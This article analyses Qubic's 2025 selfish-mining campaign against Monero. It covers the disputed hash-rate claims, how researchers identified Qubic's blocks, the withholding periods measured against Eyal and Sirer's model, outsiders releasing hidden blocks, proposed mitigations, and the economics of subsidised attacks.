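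Qubic's share of Monero's hash power rose from under 2 percent in May to over 27 percent in July, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025). Ivancheglo announced that Qubic would seek a majority in August as an "economic demo" and would stop reporting its hash rate. Miners responded with a boycott. DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic's thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* puts Qubic's peak at up to 40 percent and its share after the boycott at 10 to 15 percent.

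Dan Dadybayo, a researcher quoted by The Block, estimated that $7,000 to $10,000 a day could buy a majority of Monero's hash rate. All Monero miners earned about $130,000 a day at the time, so the estimate is plausible only if the buyer also keeps the block rewards. Miners with half the hash rate would earn about $65,000 a day, and the payment would amount to a bonus of 11 to 15 percent.

Qubic's technical documentation, *custom mining*, describes a single dispatcher that sends out tasks, and nodes called computors that return solutions. The network counts the solutions to calculate each computor's earnings. If miners' pay depended on the same count, an individual miner would have had little reason to care whether a particular block went stale.

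The outside subsidy may have been small. According to Qubic's figures in ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*, Qubic mined about 750 units of Monero during its claimed takeover and paid computors and miners about $200,000 in QUBIC. At the price of $248 reported in TAO Daily's *Qubic Claims 51% Control of Monero in Hashrate Battle*, the Monero was worth about $186,000. Qubic also earned Tari, another cryptocurrency, from the same work.

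### The claim of a majority

On August 12, Qubic announced that it had more than half of Monero's hash power. Its press release, published by The Defiant as *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"*, claimed that it had outpaced the rest of the network "over a sustained window". Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?* traces the figure to a window of only about four hours, in which Qubic mined 63 of 122 blocks.

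Qubic's community paid one of its critics, Deshe, to check the claim that Qubic controlled a majority of Monero's hash power. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe found that Qubic had mined 250 of the 699 blocks in the 24 hours to noon on August 12, or 35.8 percent. Because withholding can raise a pool's share of main-chain blocks above its share of hash power, Deshe estimated Qubic's hash power at 28 percent or more of the total and considered a majority implausible.

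Short peaks in a pool's share of blocks are weak evidence that it has a majority of the hash power. Monero's miners find about 30 blocks an hour, and a pool with 35 percent of the hash power has roughly a one in 15 chance of finding at least half of them in any given hour. The developer Riccardo Spagni, who posts as fluffypony, argued that if Qubic really had a majority, it would have kept going, taken the rewards and driven other miners out, as quoted in The Defiant's *Monero faces network reorg community split over Qubic role*.

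Some of Qubic's hash power was probably new to Monero. If Qubic had only persuaded existing Monero miners to withhold, difficulty should have fallen. It didn't, and Deshe concluded that Qubic had raised the network's real hash power by around 5 percent.

### Identifying Qubic's blocks

Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. (Lee wrote the earlier paper on detective mining with a different Kim.) They combined three kinds of data:

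- **Blocks from Monero nodes.** They ran their own node from September 29 to October 17, 2025, and used public nodes for earlier blocks. They also collected stale blocks from the five most responsive of 20 public nodes.
- **Qubic's mining jobs.** From September 26, they asked Qubic's pool every five seconds which block its miners were building on.
- **Community records.** Two Monero users, Sergei Chernykh and DataHoarder, had monitored Qubic's network and supplied a list of its blocks.

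Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a spare field of the reward transaction. Qubic also published its view keys, but only after each week had ended. These keys let anyone see which rewards an address had received.

Lee and Kim first used the pattern to identify 13,000 blocks. Community records confirmed 12,989 of these and added 782 that the pattern had missed. Lee and Kim kept the other 11, which resembled confirmed Qubic blocks at the same heights. Qubic therefore mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks observed from the start of August to October 17, or 23.38 percent.

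This count includes stale blocks, so it estimates hash power better than Qubic's share of the main chain does. In a few individual hours, the share approached or passed 50 percent, but it never reached 51 percent over a day or a week.

### Ten periods of withholding

To find out when Qubic was withholding, the researchers looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more stale blocks in every hour. They joined nearby stretches, which left ten periods totalling 430 hours. Qubic's average share in these periods was 28.33 percent.

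Longer forks became much more common during the busy periods. At other times, forks almost always involved a single stale block. Qubic's blocks also tended to have timestamps no later than those of rival blocks, which is consistent with a pool finding blocks first and hiding them. Lee and Kim checked the timestamps against Qubic's mining jobs and found no sign of systematic manipulation.

A new calculation from their figures puts Qubic's losses at about 25 percent of the blocks it found in the ten periods, and other miners' losses at about 15 percent. Eyal and Sirer's model predicts that a group of this size that loses every tie will lose 31 percent of its blocks, and other miners 16 percent. Other miners' losses were close to the prediction and Qubic's were lower, but Qubic still lost too many blocks for withholding to be profitable.

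Qubic was more cautious in the eighth and longest period than in the first, third and fourth. In those earlier periods, most of the branches it published were one block longer than the branches they replaced, as in the standard strategy. In the eighth, many were two blocks longer, so Qubic was publishing earlier, before its lead shrank to one block.

Lee and Kim modelled this caution by changing one rule of the standard strategy. If the group has three hidden blocks and outsiders find one, it publishes all three immediately instead of only the oldest. For a group with 28.33 percent of the hash power that loses every tie, the standard strategy earns 24.56 percent of the blocks and the cautious one earns 23.71 percent. Qubic earned 25.75 percent, more than either prediction but less than its share of the hash power.

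The results varied widely. The predictions for individual periods below are new calculations from Eyal and Sirer's formula:

| Period | Qubic's estimated hash power | Predicted share of main chain | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 8 | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

Qubic had more than a third of the hash power in only five of the ten periods. When one of its blocks tied with a rival block, very few other miners built on Qubic's, because it usually reached nodes later. In theory, such a group should usually earn less by withholding than by mining honestly, and Qubic did. It earned more than honest mining would have in the first and third periods, but these contained only 508 and 326 main-chain blocks, so luck could explain the difference.

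### What the campaign earned

Qubic could still have profited if lower difficulty after each withholding period had made up for the blocks it lost. Lee and Kim therefore counted its rewards in the gaps between periods as well:

| | Blocks Qubic earned | Expected from honest mining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten withholding periods | 3,239 | 3,650 | −411 |
| Gaps after them | 7,806 | 7,855 | −49 |
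| Total | 11,045 | 11,505 | −460 |

The total is 4.0 percent below the honest baseline. At $130,000 a day for all miners, 460 blocks were worth about $83,000.

To estimate how much the lower difficulty helped, the researchers added enough imaginary blocks to each withholding period to bring the chain back to its normal speed, then recalculated the difficulty. At that higher difficulty, Qubic would have earned only 7,344 blocks in the gaps between periods. The campaign therefore gained Qubic about 462 blocks, or 6.3 percent. After the eighth period, for example, Qubic recovered 128 of the 262 blocks it had lost because difficulty was lower.

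The estimated gain of 462 blocks is larger than the 411 lost while withholding. If these figures are accurate, withholding roughly broke even and something else reduced Qubic's income in the gaps. But the recalculated difficulty is only an estimate, and the data don't show what else could have reduced that income. The comparison with honest mining is more direct, although it doesn't prove that withholding caused the whole shortfall.

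Missing data probably don't explain the result. If the records lacked many of the other miners' stale blocks, they would exaggerate Qubic's hash power and therefore its losses. But by a rough calculation, about 2,000 such blocks would have to be missing to remove the shortfall, more than the 1,780 or so in the records. The researchers also tried 80 ways of defining the withholding periods, and in all of them Qubic earned less during those periods than its hash power should have provided.

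### Two Qubic blocks on one parent

In the second period, Qubic had 38 percent of the hash power and lost all 14 ties in which one of its blocks faced a single rival block. If it had won each tie with a probability equal to its share of the hash power, the chance of losing all 14 would have been less than one in 800.

Qubic's machines also competed with each other. Lee and Kim found eleven heights at which Qubic had mined at least two blocks on top of the same parent. A pool gains nothing from the second block, because only one can enter the main chain. At two of these heights, another miner's block entered the main chain instead of either of Qubic's.

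An honest pool can occasionally mine two blocks at the same height too, as F2Pool did in Bitcoin. In *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337*, b10c suggests ordinary causes, such as two machines finding blocks at nearly the same moment or a pool running several servers. But nine of Qubic's eleven cases happened between August 14 and 17, and six of them within about 95 minutes. Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic failed to coordinate its jobs in the early days of the campaign, but they couldn't confirm this because their record of the jobs starts later.

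A Bitcoin cartel would have more time between blocks to pass on new work. But it would have to synchronise the servers of separate companies, and Qubic had trouble with a single dispatcher.

### Outsiders open the hidden blocks

Qubic's open network let Monero users see some of its hidden blocks:

1. Observers connected to the network from several places and recorded the tasks that Qubic sent out. Each task contained a block template.
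2. They recorded the solutions that came back and matched them to the tasks.
3. If they had all the parts, they assembled the complete Monero block.
4. They sent it to Monero nodes before Qubic planned to release it.

Qubic began to encrypt the solutions, at first with a simple scheme. The observers broke it by using predictable parts of each message to work out the key. Qubic then changed its encryption several times, replaced its keys regularly and sent messages by different routes.

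Qubic defended itself more effectively by leaving transactions out of the templates it shared, so observers could no longer assemble a block until Qubic published it. This also made detective mining riskier, since a miner who built on a hidden block couldn't be sure Qubic would ever release the missing data. Lee and Kim note that Qubic came to rely on fewer dispatching points and became more centralised.

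Nobody knows how much the early releases hurt Qubic. Monero had no coordinated way of using them, and network delays could have affected the same forks.

Monero's developers also considered changing how nodes choose between branches. In *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, tevador proposed that a block arriving more than five seconds after a rival at the same height should add nothing to its branch's weight. According to figures tevador cites, a withholder with 48 percent of the hash power would then earn about 64 percent of the rewards instead of 88 percent. The rule would no longer apply if the withholder's branch was three blocks longer. tevador later acknowledged in *Share or Perish (selfish mining mitigation)* that the rule couldn't prevent the deeper forks Monero had recently suffered.

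Several of those forks replaced nine blocks, according to Protos' *Qubic continues to wreak havoc on Monero with multiple reorgs*. Qubic said it deliberately stayed below ten, the number of blocks that Monero users must wait before spending money they have received. On September 14, a longer branch replaced 18 blocks. bitbank's *Monero上で18ブロックの再編成が発生 約117件の取引が無効化* reports that Ivancheglo denied involvement and describes the cause as unclear.

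### When block rewards aren't the only income

Qubic may have been willing to lose money on mining because the campaign brought it attention. Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, called it "a costly advertising gimmick". But a direct loss of $83,000 would be only about 0.03 percent of the $300 million market value that Qubic reported for its token in its press release.

It isn't clear that Qubic benefited from the publicity. DL News reported that QUBIC had risen by more than 70 percent in the two weeks around the boycott. But from August 1 to October 17, the token fell by 43.2 percent, while Monero fell by 1.0 percent. These prices provide little support for the idea that Qubic profited by damaging Monero, although they can't show what would have happened without the campaign. Qubic sold the Monero it mined, so it had a reason to avoid a collapse in Monero's price.

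The models in the earlier sections assume that miners care only about block rewards. If a group also receives an outside income b, measured as a percentage of all mining revenue, withholding beats honest mining when:

R + b > α

Given Qubic's average hash power during the ten periods and its actual share of the main chain, b would have to exceed about 2.6 percentage points once difficulty had adjusted. A group with a token to promote could therefore withhold at a size where Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a loss. This applies only to income that depends on withholding, because a bonus miners would also receive for honest work doesn't favour either strategy.

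Outside money can also hold a group together when withholding produces no surplus to divide. The coordinator bears the losses, and miners only have to compare their pay with what other pools offer. However, such miners have little loyalty. By April 2026, Qubic had stopped mining Monero and moved to Dogecoin, according to MEXC's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (2026).

Somebody could try to recruit Bitcoin miners in the same way, because they too can change pools within minutes. Bitcoin's fixed rewards total 450 bitcoins a day. If miners with half the hash power would switch for the 11 to 15 percent bonus that Dadybayo's estimate implies, the recruiter would need about 24 to 35 bitcoins a day, plus reserves to cover bad luck in finding blocks.

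Bitcoin miners might demand more than that, since they couldn't use their machines for anything else if an attack damaged the currency. Zawy considers such specialised hardware a requirement for secure mining. A commenter replied that it creates another danger, because governments could take over the factories that make the chips. Miners have less reason to refuse, however, if they expect the attack to continue whether or not they join.
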